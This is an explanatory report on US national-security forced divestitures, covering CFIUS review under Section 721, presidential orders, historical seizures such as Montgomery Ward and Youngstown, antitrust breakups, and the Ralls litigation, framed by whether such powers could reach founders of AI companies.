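# Forced sale of companies on national-security grounds, and whether it could reach the founders of AI firms

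## How a national-security review can force an owner to sell

A forced divestiture is a sale of shares or assets that a government requires the owner to make. In the United States, forced divestitures on national-security grounds usually rely on Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, a 1988 provision that lets the president prohibit or undo certain foreign investments. The president acts after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury. The order can come long after the purchase, so an owner who has held a company for five years may have to find a buyer within months.

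The grounds on which the US government can force a foreign buyer to give up an American business are fairly well settled. It is less settled whether, and on what grounds, the government could force an American to give up an American company they founded. Founders of companies that build advanced AI systems have some reason to ask, because governments increasingly treat that technology as a security matter. Any answer has to distinguish between what present statutes allow, what Congress could allow with a new statute, and what officials have obtained by pressure alone.

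President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, and at first it could study foreign investment but not stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces how its powers later grew. Congress passed Section 721 in 1988, largely out of concern over Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. In 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates had tried to buy operations at six American ports, Congress wrote CFIUS itself into law. A 2018 act extended its reach to some minority stakes and some land purchases.

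### From filing to order

Most reviews begin because the parties to a deal ask for one. Filing is voluntary except in certain cases, mainly some investments in businesses with critical technologies and some that give a foreign government a substantial interest. The parties can file either a full notice or a shorter declaration. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that the declaration doesn't give it enough information to decide, or open a review on its own initiative.

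A full notice starts a 45-day review. The Director of National Intelligence, who has no vote on the committee, analyzes the threat, and the agencies weigh that analysis together with the vulnerability of the American business and the likely consequences for national security. If they find a risk that the parties have not removed, they investigate for up to 45 more days. They also investigate if a foreign government would gain control or critical infrastructure is at stake, unless senior officials determine that the deal will not impair national security. In extraordinary circumstances, the committee can add 15 days.

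Parties who run out of time under these deadlines can withdraw their notice, with the committee's consent, and refile it, which restarts the clock. According to CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025, parties withdrew 61 of that year's 207 notices and refiled 51. In most of these withdrawals, the parties had been told by the committee that their deal posed a security risk and wanted more time to consider the committee's terms.

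Those terms take the form of a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions under which a deal can stand. CFIUS can negotiate these conditions or impose them. The measures it adopted in 2025 included separate computer networks, limits on who may see sensitive technology, government-approved directors, and voting trusts that keep the foreign investor out of decisions. They also included measures to facilitate a "voluntary" divestiture of all or part of the American business. An owner can therefore end up selling under an agreement with CFIUS, without an order from the president.

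Only the president can prohibit a deal outright. If no conditions would be adequate, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, unless the parties abandon it first. The president then has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

*Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565* (2018) lets the president "suspend or prohibit" a covered transaction for as long as he considers appropriate, but it contains no general power to make people sell companies. Prohibiting a pending deal stops it, but if the buyer already owns the business, the purchase has to be unwound, and in practice the owner has to sell to somebody else. If the owner doesn't comply, the president can direct the Attorney General to ask a federal district court for "divestment relief". The Department of Justice first did this in February 2026, against the Chinese owner of the display company Jupiter Systems.

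### What the president must find, and what a court may ask

Before prohibiting a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign person acquiring an interest "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He must also find that no other law gives him adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the danger. When making this second finding, he may disregard the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets him block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

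Neither requirement is hard to meet. The word "might" means that the buyer need not have done anything wrong, or even have planned to. Congress also loosened the wording in 2018. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, the evidence previously had to concern "the foreign interest exercising control". It can now concern any foreign person who would acquire an interest through the deal. The statute lets the president judge whether other laws are adequate, so the requirement about those laws does little to make presidential action a last resort.

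Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's findings or his decision to prohibit a transaction, so an owner cannot sue to prove that he poses no threat. He can still challenge the fairness of the procedure. Any challenge to an action under Section 721 must go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. In a case brought by the wind-farm company Ralls, that court held that CFIUS owes the parties due process before it deprives them of property.

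### Why a deal that nobody filed stays open

Filing is mostly voluntary and can end in an order to sell, but companies still file to get a safe harbor. Once CFIUS has told the parties in writing that it has completed all action on a deal, or the president has announced that he will not act, the government cannot ordinarily review that deal again.

CFIUS can still reopen a cleared deal if a party gave it false or misleading material information, or left material information out. It can also reopen a deal after a material breach of a mitigation agreement, if the agency monitoring the agreement certifies the breach and CFIUS has no other adequate remedy. The breach had to be intentional until Congress removed that requirement in 2018. This exception matters to many owners because CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025.

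A deal that nobody filed has no such protection, and no time limit applies to it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) cites former officials who told Congress that an unfiled deal stays "open to executive branch scrutiny permanently." By law, CFIUS must maintain a process for finding such deals. Jupiter Systems is the standard example. Its buyer did not report the 2020 purchase, CFIUS requested and received a notice in 2024, and the order to sell came in 2025.

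The safe harbor also covers only the deal that CFIUS cleared. Suppose CFIUS clears a foreign investor's four percent stake in a company with critical technology, and a year later the investor buys five percent more and gains the right to name a director. The regulations treat the later purchase as a new transaction, which CFIUS can review.

### Foreign persons, control and covered transactions

Because no court will reweigh the threat, the law's definitions are the main limit on the president's power. He can prohibit only a "covered transaction", and his finding must concern a "foreign person". Treasury regulations define both terms (31 CFR part 800).

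A foreign person is any foreign national, foreign government or foreign entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. In one of the official examples, which FindLaw reproduces along with the definition, a parent organized abroad controls a company organized in the United States, and foreigners own half of the parent's shares. The American company is then both a foreign person and a US business. Incorporation in Delaware is therefore no defense, which is how the 2026 order against HieFo, a Delaware company that a Chinese citizen controls, came within the statute. The examples also show that a company operating only abroad is not a foreign person if US nationals wholly own and control it.

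For individuals, the test is nationality. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a foreign national as any individual other than a US national, regardless of where the person lives or where the company has its office.

Control is the most flexible of these terms. It means the power to decide important matters for a company, even if no one uses that power. It can come from shares, board seats, contracts, a special share or informal arrangements to act together. Important matters include selling the main assets, choosing new lines of business, and appointing or dismissing senior managers. eCFR's *Control*, in the government's online edition of the regulations, gives official examples. They show that control depends mainly on the rights that come with the shares, so a small stake can be enough. An investor with 7 percent of the votes controls a company if it can also terminate the company's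 significant contracts. So does an investor with 9 percent and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only the usual protections for minority shareholders does not.

A covered transaction, finally, is a deal of one of these kinds:

- a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of a US business;
- a smaller investment in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if it brings access to nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in certain decisions;
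- a purchase or lease of certain real estate, for instance near a military base;
- a change in an existing investor's rights that would produce control or an investment of the smaller kind;
- an arrangement that the parties designed to evade review.

This list does not cover an American buying an American company from another American. Every item requires a deal, and every item except the evasion clause requires a foreign person to be involved in it. The evasion clause applies only where a deal would otherwise have come under review.

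### Newly founded companies

A foreigner who starts a company in the United States has not acquired one. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a foreign corporation sets up a new American subsidiary, arranges the financing, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. Assuming no other relevant facts, this "greenfield" investment is not a covered control transaction, though the separate rules on real estate may apply to the site. The example concerns a corporation, but a foreign national is also a foreign person, so the same reasoning should apply to an individual founder.

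The exemption is narrow. In the next example, a start-up has already incorporated, registered a domain name, hired people and rented an office, all without foreign involvement. A foreign investor then provides early funding on terms that could give it control. CFIUS can review the deal because the investor is acquiring an existing US business, even though the business is new. The exemption therefore covers a foreigner who is involved from the beginning, but not one who arrives a few months later.

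A similar distinction applies to asset purchases. A foreign buyer acquires a US business if it takes a company's customer lists, promotional material, trademarks, domain names and internet presence along with its proprietary software, but not if it takes only the software. A foreign founder who builds a company partly by buying pieces of existing ones may therefore bring it under the committee's jurisdiction.

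The Trump administration has proposed narrowing the exemption for new companies. The president issued the White House memorandum *America First Investment Policy* (2025) on February 21, 2025. The law firm Taft's *Allies and Adversaries* lists wider CFIUS authority over greenfield investments among the memorandum's proposals and notes that the memorandum created no immediate legal obligations. The greenfield example was still in the regulations in February 2026. So far, the steps that have followed from the policy mostly point toward easier filing. In 2025 the Treasury launched a pilot program to speed up reviews for investors it already knows, and in February 2026 it asked for public comment on a permanent version, as Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026) describes. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still reported complaints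 from some members of Congress that Chinese investments in new operations may fall outside the committee's authority.

The Treasury probably could not close this gap by regulation alone, because the statute's main category is a "merger, acquisition, or takeover", and founding a company is not one of these.

### How often presidents use the power

Formal orders are rare. In 2025 CFIUS handled 347 filings, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices and attached conditions to 25. Parties abandoned seven deals because the committee saw no way to remove the security risk or because they would not accept its terms, and three more for commercial reasons. The president issued two orders, both requiring the owner to divest. From 2016 through 2025 the committee received 2,263 notices, and nine of them, or about one in 250, led to a presidential decision.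 Many parties withdraw and refile, so there were fewer deals than notices, and the share of deals that led to a presidential decision was somewhat higher.

These figures do not show how often owners have to sell, because the law forbids CFIUS to disclose most of what parties tell it, including the fact that they have filed. Sales by agreement therefore usually become public only if a company announces them. Grindr's Chinese owner sold the dating app in 2020 under such an agreement, and the president issued no order against it. The prospect of an order is often enough, since parties who expect one tend to withdraw first.

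Yearly counts of the orders differ because CFIUS assigns each order to the year its review began, while the Congressional Research Service uses the year it was signed. Both methods give nine orders since 2016, and two earlier orders bring the total through August 2026 to eleven.

| Year | President | Buyer | Business or property | Had the deal already closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | G. H. W. Bush | CATIC | MAMCO, aircraft parts | Yes |
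| 2012 | Obama | Ralls | Four wind-farm projects | Yes |
| 2016 | Obama | Grand Chip | US business of Aixtron, semiconductor equipment | No |
| 2017 | Trump | Canyon Bridge | Lattice, semiconductors | No |
| 2018 | Trump | Broadcom | Qualcomm, semiconductors | No |
| 2020 | Trump | Shiji | StayNTouch, hotel software | Yes |
| 2020 | Trump | ByteDance | Musical.ly, later part of TikTok | Yes; order not enforced |
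| 2024 | Biden | MineOne | Land for cryptocurrency mining | Yes |
| 2025 | Biden | Nippon Steel | US Steel | No; order later reversed |
| 2025 | Trump | Suirui | Jupiter Systems, display equipment | Yes |
| 2026 | Trump | HieFo | EMCORE's chip business | Yes |

Seven of the eleven orders targeted purchases that had already closed, and only these were forced sales in the strict sense. The other four stopped deals before they closed, so the buyers lost no property. Nine of the eleven buyers had Chinese owners or backers. The other two were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Nippon Steel of Japan, and neither was forced to sell a company it already owned.

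A review of a foreign buyer can also give the US government a lasting say in an American company, as happened with US Steel. In January 2025 President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion purchase of the company. President Trump had CFIUS review the deal again, which was possible because the safe harbor protects only deals that the government has allowed, and he then reversed the prohibition. The new review ended in a mitigation agreement that gives the government some rights in US Steel, including a golden share, which gives its holder a say over specified company decisions however small a part of the company it represents. Under CFIUS regulations, a "special share" is one of the means by which a holder can control a company.

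## Before 1988: how the United States took or broke up American-owned companies

Section 721 applies only to deals that involve a foreign person, but the US government was taking companies away from American owners long before Congress enacted it. Officials seized plants in wartime, ran them for weeks or months, and gave them back. In peacetime, regulators and courts used general economic laws to make companies give up businesses or shares permanently, though the owners kept the value of what they gave up. Enemy owners could lose a company permanently and receive nothing for it.

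### Enemy owners lost the company itself

The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the government take over enemy property in the United States during World War I. An official called the Alien Property Custodian held the property, and a 1918 amendment let him sell it to Americans. That December he auctioned the American business of Bayer, the German drug company. Sterling Products, an American firm, bought it for about $5.3 million, and Bayer did not recover the American rights to its own name until 1994.

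In December 1941 Congress widened the act to cover the property of any foreign country or national, enemy or not. The government used it in 1942 to take General Aniline & Film, a maker of dyes and photographic film, because it believed the German chemical group IG Farben controlled the company through a Swiss firm. Being a Delaware corporation did not protect General Aniline, just as it did not protect HieFo in 2026. The government held most of the shares until 1965, when it sold them to the public after a settlement with the Swiss firm.

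A 1948 statute barred German and Japanese owners from recovering property the government had taken from them during the war, or being paid for it. Owners who were not enemies could sue to get their property back, including an American whose company the custodian had seized by mistake. Like Section 721, the Trading with the Enemy Act depended on who the owner was and required no wrongdoing. It was much harsher, because an owner who sells under a presidential order today receives the sale price. In 1977 Congress limited the act's emergency powers to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies. Under IEEPA, the president can ordinarily freeze foreign-owned property but not take title to it.

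### American owners lost control: Montgomery Ward

During World War II the government also seized American-owned companies, usually because a labor dispute had stopped work. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen such seizures. Most of these companies made war materials. The most controversial seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company with about 600 stores and 78,000 employees.

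Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. In 1942 he accepted a union contract only after President Roosevelt personally ordered him to, and when it ran out a year later he refused to renew it. The National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, told him to extend the contract but could not enforce its decisions. Workers in Chicago went on strike on April 12, 1944.

Roosevelt relied on the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which let the president take immediate possession of a "plant, mine, or facility" equipped to manufacture, produce or mine things useful to the war. The president first had to investigate and proclaim that a labor dispute had interrupted work there, that the interruption would unduly delay the war effort, and that a seizure was necessary to keep the plant running. Attorney General Francis Biddle advised Roosevelt that the act covered Montgomery Ward. He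 also advised that Roosevelt could seize the company under his constitutional powers alone, reasoning that a modern war depends on a stable civilian economy.

In *Executive Order 9438*, Roosevelt (1944) told the secretary of commerce to take over the company's Chicago properties and run them on the terms that the War Labor Board had set. The secretary could also exercise the company's contractual rights. He had to return the properties within 60 days of determining that the plants were working as efficiently as before the dispute. On April 27, Avery refused to leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it. He went on managing most of the company's affairs by telephone. *Defiance and Consequences* (American Heritage Center, 2018) records that a Gallup poll found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake,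 and that the secretary returned the company to its managers on May 9.

After another strike in December, Roosevelt had the Army seize Montgomery Ward properties in nine cities. This time the government asked a court to confirm that the seizure was lawful, and at first it lost. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the 1943 act covered producers, while Montgomery Ward was almost entirely a distributor. The judge also rejected the constitutional argument, writing that the president might seize supplies in a theater of war but could not take a business far from the fighting just because a labor dispute might someday affect deliveries.

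The judge suspended his ruling while the government appealed, so the government kept the properties. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit then reversed him by a divided vote in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945). The majority noted that the company's own factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold, but read "production" broadly enough to include handling and transporting goods. The government returned the properties on October 18, 1945, the day before its response was due in the Supreme Court. The justices set aside the appeals ruling and had the case dismissed as moot. Montgomery Ward had lost control of the properties for almost ten months, and the courts never finally decided whether the seizure was lawful.

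The shareholders owned the company throughout. The Constitution entitles an owner to compensation for the loss of possession, though the sum can be small. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a coal mine by running it for several months in 1943 to end a strike, and upheld an award of $2,241.26 for losses that government operation had caused.

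### Youngstown and the limits of presidential power

The government tried the same approach in the Korean War, which led to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on presidential seizures. Late in 1951, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board. The union accepted the board's proposed terms, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

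Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer made the companies' own presidents operating managers for the United States, and the order allowed the companies to keep paying dividends. The order also required him to return the mills once the government no longer needed them for national defense.

But Truman had no statute like the one Roosevelt had used. The government's power to seize plants under the War Labor Disputes Act had ended on December 31, 1946, when Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities. When Congress passed the Taft-Hartley labor act in 1947, it rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in emergencies. The act instead let the president ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. Truman's lawyers therefore argued that the Constitution gave him the power to seize plants. The lawyers copied most of this argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs,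 according to Waxman and Weitzman.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production. Black called that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers" and added that Congress could authorize the taking of private property for public use.

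The government had also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later if the seizure was unlawful. The Court disagreed, because earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for a seizure that officials had no authority to make, and because the damage to a going business would be hard to measure. Truman returned the mills after just under eight weeks, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

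Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. If Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest. He has all his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate to him. If a court still finds the action unconstitutional, this usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
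2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may both be able to act. The outcome is then likely to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If the action is incompatible with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest. A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all.

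Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already provided procedures for seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, condemning property, and dealing with strikes that endangered the economy. Truman had used none of these procedures.

As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant, taking a position close to the one he now rejected. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, quoted the wartime attorneys general against the majority. He argued that presidents had often seized plants in emergencies without specific authority and that no statute forbade them to. Truman had told Congress about the seizure at once and promised to abide by its decision, so Vinson saw no threat to the separation of powers.

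The majority did not agree on how far a president can go when Congress has been silent. Justice William O. Douglas thought only Congress could authorize a seizure, because the Constitution requires payment for property and only Congress can raise the money. Justice Tom Clark believed the president has extensive independent power in a grave emergency, and he voted against Truman only because Congress had set procedures for the situation. *Youngstown* therefore does not rule out every seizure that no statute authorizes.

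A presidential order to sell under Section 721 falls in Jackson's first category. An order to an American owner with no foreign link could not rely on that section, and a court might put it in the third category if it decided that Congress had deliberately limited forced sales of this kind to foreign owners. That outcome is uncertain, because a court could also decide that a law about foreign investment does not address American owners.

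### Forced sales under general economic laws

With authority from Congress, the government has permanently broken up American companies much larger than Montgomery Ward. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 covered holding companies that controlled gas and electric companies by owning their shares. Congress had found that these groups overcharged their subsidiaries, issued unsound securities and were too spread out for any state to regulate. Section 11(b)(1) required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to limit each group, with some exceptions, to a single connected utility system, and the group had to dispose of the rest.

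The North American Company challenged this requirement. It stood at the top of about 80 corporations worth more than $2.3 billion on paper. They supplied electricity to over three million customers and did business in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The company said it was simply a large investor, and it did let local managers run its utilities. In *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court answered that a shareholder can dominate a company without using its power, especially if the managers already agree with it. CFIUS now takes a similar view of control.

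North American also made three constitutional arguments. The first was that owning shares is not interstate commerce, so Congress could not regulate it. The Court replied that a holding company's shares were the source of all its dealings across state lines, and that Congress could order the company to give up those shares if they made harmful practices possible.

The company argued next that the government was taking its property without compensation, because the group was worth more together than in parts. The Court held that Congress could decide that the harm to the public outweighed this advantage. It also relied on the act's safeguards, under which a breakup plan had to be fair, the SEC and a court both had to examine it, and nobody had to dump shares on the market for cash. In many cases, the holding company could give the shares to its own shareholders. North American permanently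 lost title to its scattered subsidiaries and received no payment from the government, but its investors kept the value of the shares.

Finally, the company said that it had committed none of the abuses that had led to the act, and asked for a chance to prove it. The Court held that this did not matter because Congress was removing possible sources of harm rather than punishing past offenders. Congress could therefore legislate for holding companies in general without proving abuse by each one. Later in 1946 the Court upheld section 11(b)(2), the companion provision that the SEC used to dissolve holding companies that served no useful purpose. It found that this provision did not necessarily destroy anything of value without just compensation either.

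These rulings show that an American owner can lose a lawful business without doing anything wrong and without payment from the Treasury. But the act applied to an entire industry, followed years of official investigation, and had the SEC apply general standards to each company after a hearing, so the rulings are weaker support for a law aimed at one owner. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

Antitrust law, which is still in force, can lead to the same result. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, arguing that the stake gave du Pont an unfair advantage in selling paints and fabrics to General Motors. The trial court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1957. The Court held that the government could challenge the purchase, however old, as long as it threatened competition, and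 that the government did not have to prove du Pont had intended to restrain trade.

The government then asked the court to make du Pont give up all of its roughly 63 million General Motors shares within ten years. Du Pont proposed to keep the shares but pass the votes on to its own shareholders. The trial judge adopted a stricter version of du Pont's plan, under which nobody could vote the shares allocated to du Pont's directors or to the du Pont family's holding companies. He feared that a full divestiture would bring heavy taxes and lower the price of both companies' shares.

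In *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered du Pont to give up all its General Motors shares, finding that taking away only the votes was not enough. It held that a court may not use a civil antitrust case to punish a company, but must order whatever will restore competition, even if this hurts private owners. CFIUS, by contrast, sometimes accepts a voting trust.

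Du Pont permanently lost title to its GM shares, but it had up to ten years to comply. The government proposed distributing about two-thirds of the shares to du Pont's ordinary shareholders as dividends and having a court-appointed trustee sell the remaining third, which would otherwise have gone to the family's holding companies. This proposed sale comes closest to a forced sale by an American founding family, although the family had not founded GM. Congress eased the tax burden with a special law in 1962. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Orders Du Pont to Disburse GM Holdings* calls the divestiture the largest that antitrust law had forced on an American company since 1911.

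### Which seizure powers survive

Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president take property from American owners by requisitioning equipment and condemning real estate for defense. Truman could have tried to use it against the steel companies, but the government told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) notes that only three of the act's seven original titles still apply, and these mainly cover priority for government orders, financial support for production, and general provisions such as Section 721. Congress added the power to undo foreign purchases under Section 721 decades after Title II expired.

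The plant-seizure clause of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is still law. Its present text, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. 3816), does not require a war, a declared emergency or a foreign owner. A seizure does, however, require several earlier steps:

1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear work once done by the Atomic Energy Commission.
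2. The government places a compulsory order with a company that makes such goods or could readily convert a plant to make them, and tells the company that the order comes under this section.
3. The company refuses or fails to give the order the required priority, to deliver on time, or to supply the right kind, quality or quantity at the agreed price. If there is no agreement, the company must still deliver and accept a price set later.

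The president can then take immediate possession of the company's plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it to produce what the government needs. The government must pay a fair rental. A company or officer who willfully disobeys the order also commits a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

In his *Youngstown* opinion, Clark pointed out that the 1948 clause covers a producer that "fails" to fill an order, while its 1916 and 1940 forerunners covered only one that refused. An owner can therefore lose control of a plant without defying the government. A separate provision lets the president require steel producers to set aside part of their output for military orders, and seize the plants of any that refuse.

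Before placing an order that requires payments above $25 million, the president must also notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can vote to block it. The Supreme Court struck down vetoes by a single house in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so such a vote would probably have no legal force, although the duty to notify and wait may still stand. In January 1991, shortly before the air campaign of the Gulf War, the president issued an executive order delegating his authority to place orders under the clause.

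A second clause, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. 4882), applies only during a war or when war is imminent. If a company refuses to give priority to a government order, to make what the government has ordered, or to supply it at a reasonable price, the president can seize any of its plants that make, or could readily be converted to make, arms or other necessary military supplies. The owner is again entitled to a fair rental. Neither clause lets the government take the owner's shares or sell the company.

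## 1988 to 2015: the first divestment orders and the Ralls case

None of these seizure powers could help officials stop Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, from buying 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering California chipmaker. Fujitsu proposed the purchase in October 1986, and the Commerce and Defense Departments objected, partly because they feared that the armed forces would come to depend on Japanese suppliers for advanced chips. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the oil-services company Schlumberger, so the officials were objecting to this buyer rather than to foreign ownership in general. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 without the government having to issue an order.

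If Fujitsu had persisted, the president would have had few ways to stop the purchase. CFIUS could still only study deals, and antitrust law applied only if the purchase threatened competition. He would have had to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat to use IEEPA, which would have been awkward with a buyer from an allied country.

Senator James Exon of Nebraska and Representative James Florio of New Jersey sponsored the provision that closed this gap. Exon's original bill also covered deals that affected "essential commerce". The Reagan administration opposed this wording because it could have turned the law into a general tool for protecting American industries, and Congress dropped it. The final text covered only national security, a term Congress chose not to define. President Reagan signed the Exon-Florio Amendment on August 23, 1988, as part of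 a large trade act, and it became Section 721 of the Defense Production Act.

The president could now block a single foreign purchase, or undo it after closing, without declaring an emergency. Reagan assigned the reviews to CFIUS by executive order.

### The first order: CATIC and MAMCO

President George H. W. Bush first used the power on February 1, 1990, against the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC). CATIC belonged to China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry, which made missiles as well as military and civilian aircraft. CATIC had bought MAMCO Manufacturing, a Seattle company that machined metal parts for aircraft.

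MAMCO was not an obvious security risk. According to the White House's *Message to the Congress* (1990), it sold much of its output to one civilian aircraft maker and had no government contracts involving classified information, although some of its machinery was subject to export controls. Bush based his finding on the buyer, citing confidential information about some of CATIC's activities that he said raised serious concerns about its future actions. He offered Congress the details only in closed session.

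MAMCO notified CFIUS of the deal voluntarily, but CATIC completed the purchase on November 30, 1989, before the review had ended. The law allowed buyers to do this at their own risk. CFIUS opened a formal investigation four days later, and Bush ordered CATIC to sell the company about two months after that.

The White House's *Order Pursuant to Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1990) gave CATIC three months to dispose of MAMCO, with a possible extension of up to three more. Until then, government employees could inspect the companies' records and equipment and interview their staff. Bush told Congress that the order was not a precedent for investment from China or any other country, but later presidents reused much of its wording.

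### The 2007 reform

Section 721 lapsed in October 1990 along with other parts of the Defense Production Act, and Congress restored it permanently in 1991. A 1992 amendment required an investigation in certain cases where a buyer acted for a foreign government. No president issued another order until 2012.

The next major change followed the dispute over American port operations in 2006. CFIUS had cleared their purchase by DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, but members of Congress from both parties objected, and a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal. DP World then agreed to sell the American operations and found an American buyer, although the president had not ordered it to.

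The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 codified CFIUS and its power to negotiate or impose mitigation conditions, and it required more reporting to Congress. A covered transaction still had to involve a foreign buyer, so the act did not extend forced divestiture to American owners.

### Ralls buys four wind-farm projects

The second order to sell led to the most important court ruling on Section 721. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), Ralls was a Delaware corporation with its main office in Georgia. Its two owners, Dawei Duan and Jialiang Wu, were Chinese nationals and executives of the Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer. Ralls looked for American sites where it could install Sany's wind turbines and show potential customers their quality.

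In March 2012 Ralls bought four companies that held the rights to develop wind farms in north-central Oregon. The companies also had building permits, agreements with landowners, and contracts to sell power to the local utility. One site was inside restricted Navy airspace, and the other three were within seven miles of it. The Navy used the area to train with drones and electronic-warfare planes, as Pace (2012) reported for the Associated Press.

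Ralls did not notify CFIUS before the purchase. The Navy asked it to move the project that was inside the restricted airspace, and Ralls did, but the new site was still inside the zone. CFIUS then invited Ralls to file a voluntary notice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2013), a CFIUS official also told Ralls that if it did not file, the Defense Department would start a review itself. Ralls filed on June 28.

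Within a month, on July 25, CFIUS ordered Ralls to halt construction, stay off the sites, and remove everything it had stored there by July 30. On August 2 the committee also barred Ralls from selling the projects until it had removed all items, including concrete foundations, and given CFIUS ten business days to object to the buyer. These interim orders deprived Ralls of most of the use of its property before the president had made a decision.

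Obama's (2012) *Order Regarding the Acquisition of Four U.S. Wind Farm Project Companies*, issued on September 28, gave Ralls 90 days to sell the projects and 14 days to clear the sites. The order named Duan and Wu personally and barred them and their companies from owning any interest in the projects. It also let CFIUS object to a buyer with close financial, family or business ties to Ralls, so the owners could not simply transfer the projects to an associate.

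The order barred Ralls, Sany and the two owners from supplying Sany equipment to anyone else for use at the sites. This suggests officials were worried about the turbines as well as the owners, but the order did not explain the threat. Ralls pointed out that other foreign-made turbines already stood in the area, and the government later conceded that foreigners owned some of those near the restricted airspace. The government may have had a good reason to treat Ralls differently, but Ralls could not find out what it was.

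### Why Ralls lost at first

Ralls had sued CFIUS about two weeks before Obama's order, and added the president as a defendant after the order. It argued that he had exceeded his statutory powers, denied it equal protection, and taken its property without the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. In February 2013 Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the first two claims against the president because Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the merits of his decision. She let the due-process claim proceed but dismissed it in October.

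In its October ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Ralls had no constitutionally protected property interest, because it had bought the projects "subject to the known risk of a Presidential veto" and had passed up the chance to get a decision before the purchase. The judge also thought Ralls had received enough process in any case, since it had known about the review, submitted arguments, answered questions, and met with CFIUS officials.

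If the first reason had been upheld, a foreign owner who closed a deal without filing would have had no constitutional right to a fair procedure, no matter how long ago the purchase was.

### What the appeals court decided

On July 15, 2014, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, reversed the ruling. Wakeman (2014) noted in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* that no federal court had previously considered how due process applied to CFIUS.

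The three judges first had to decide whether they could hear the case. The government argued that Section 721's bar on judicial review covered even the president's choice of how much to tell Ralls. The court disagreed because, under its precedents, a statute keeps constitutional claims out of court only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant it to. The judges read the bar as covering the final decision to prohibit a deal, but not the procedure that led to it. In one of the precedents, people who wanted back property that the government had seized during World War II had been able to challenge the procedure, although the statute made the decision itself final.

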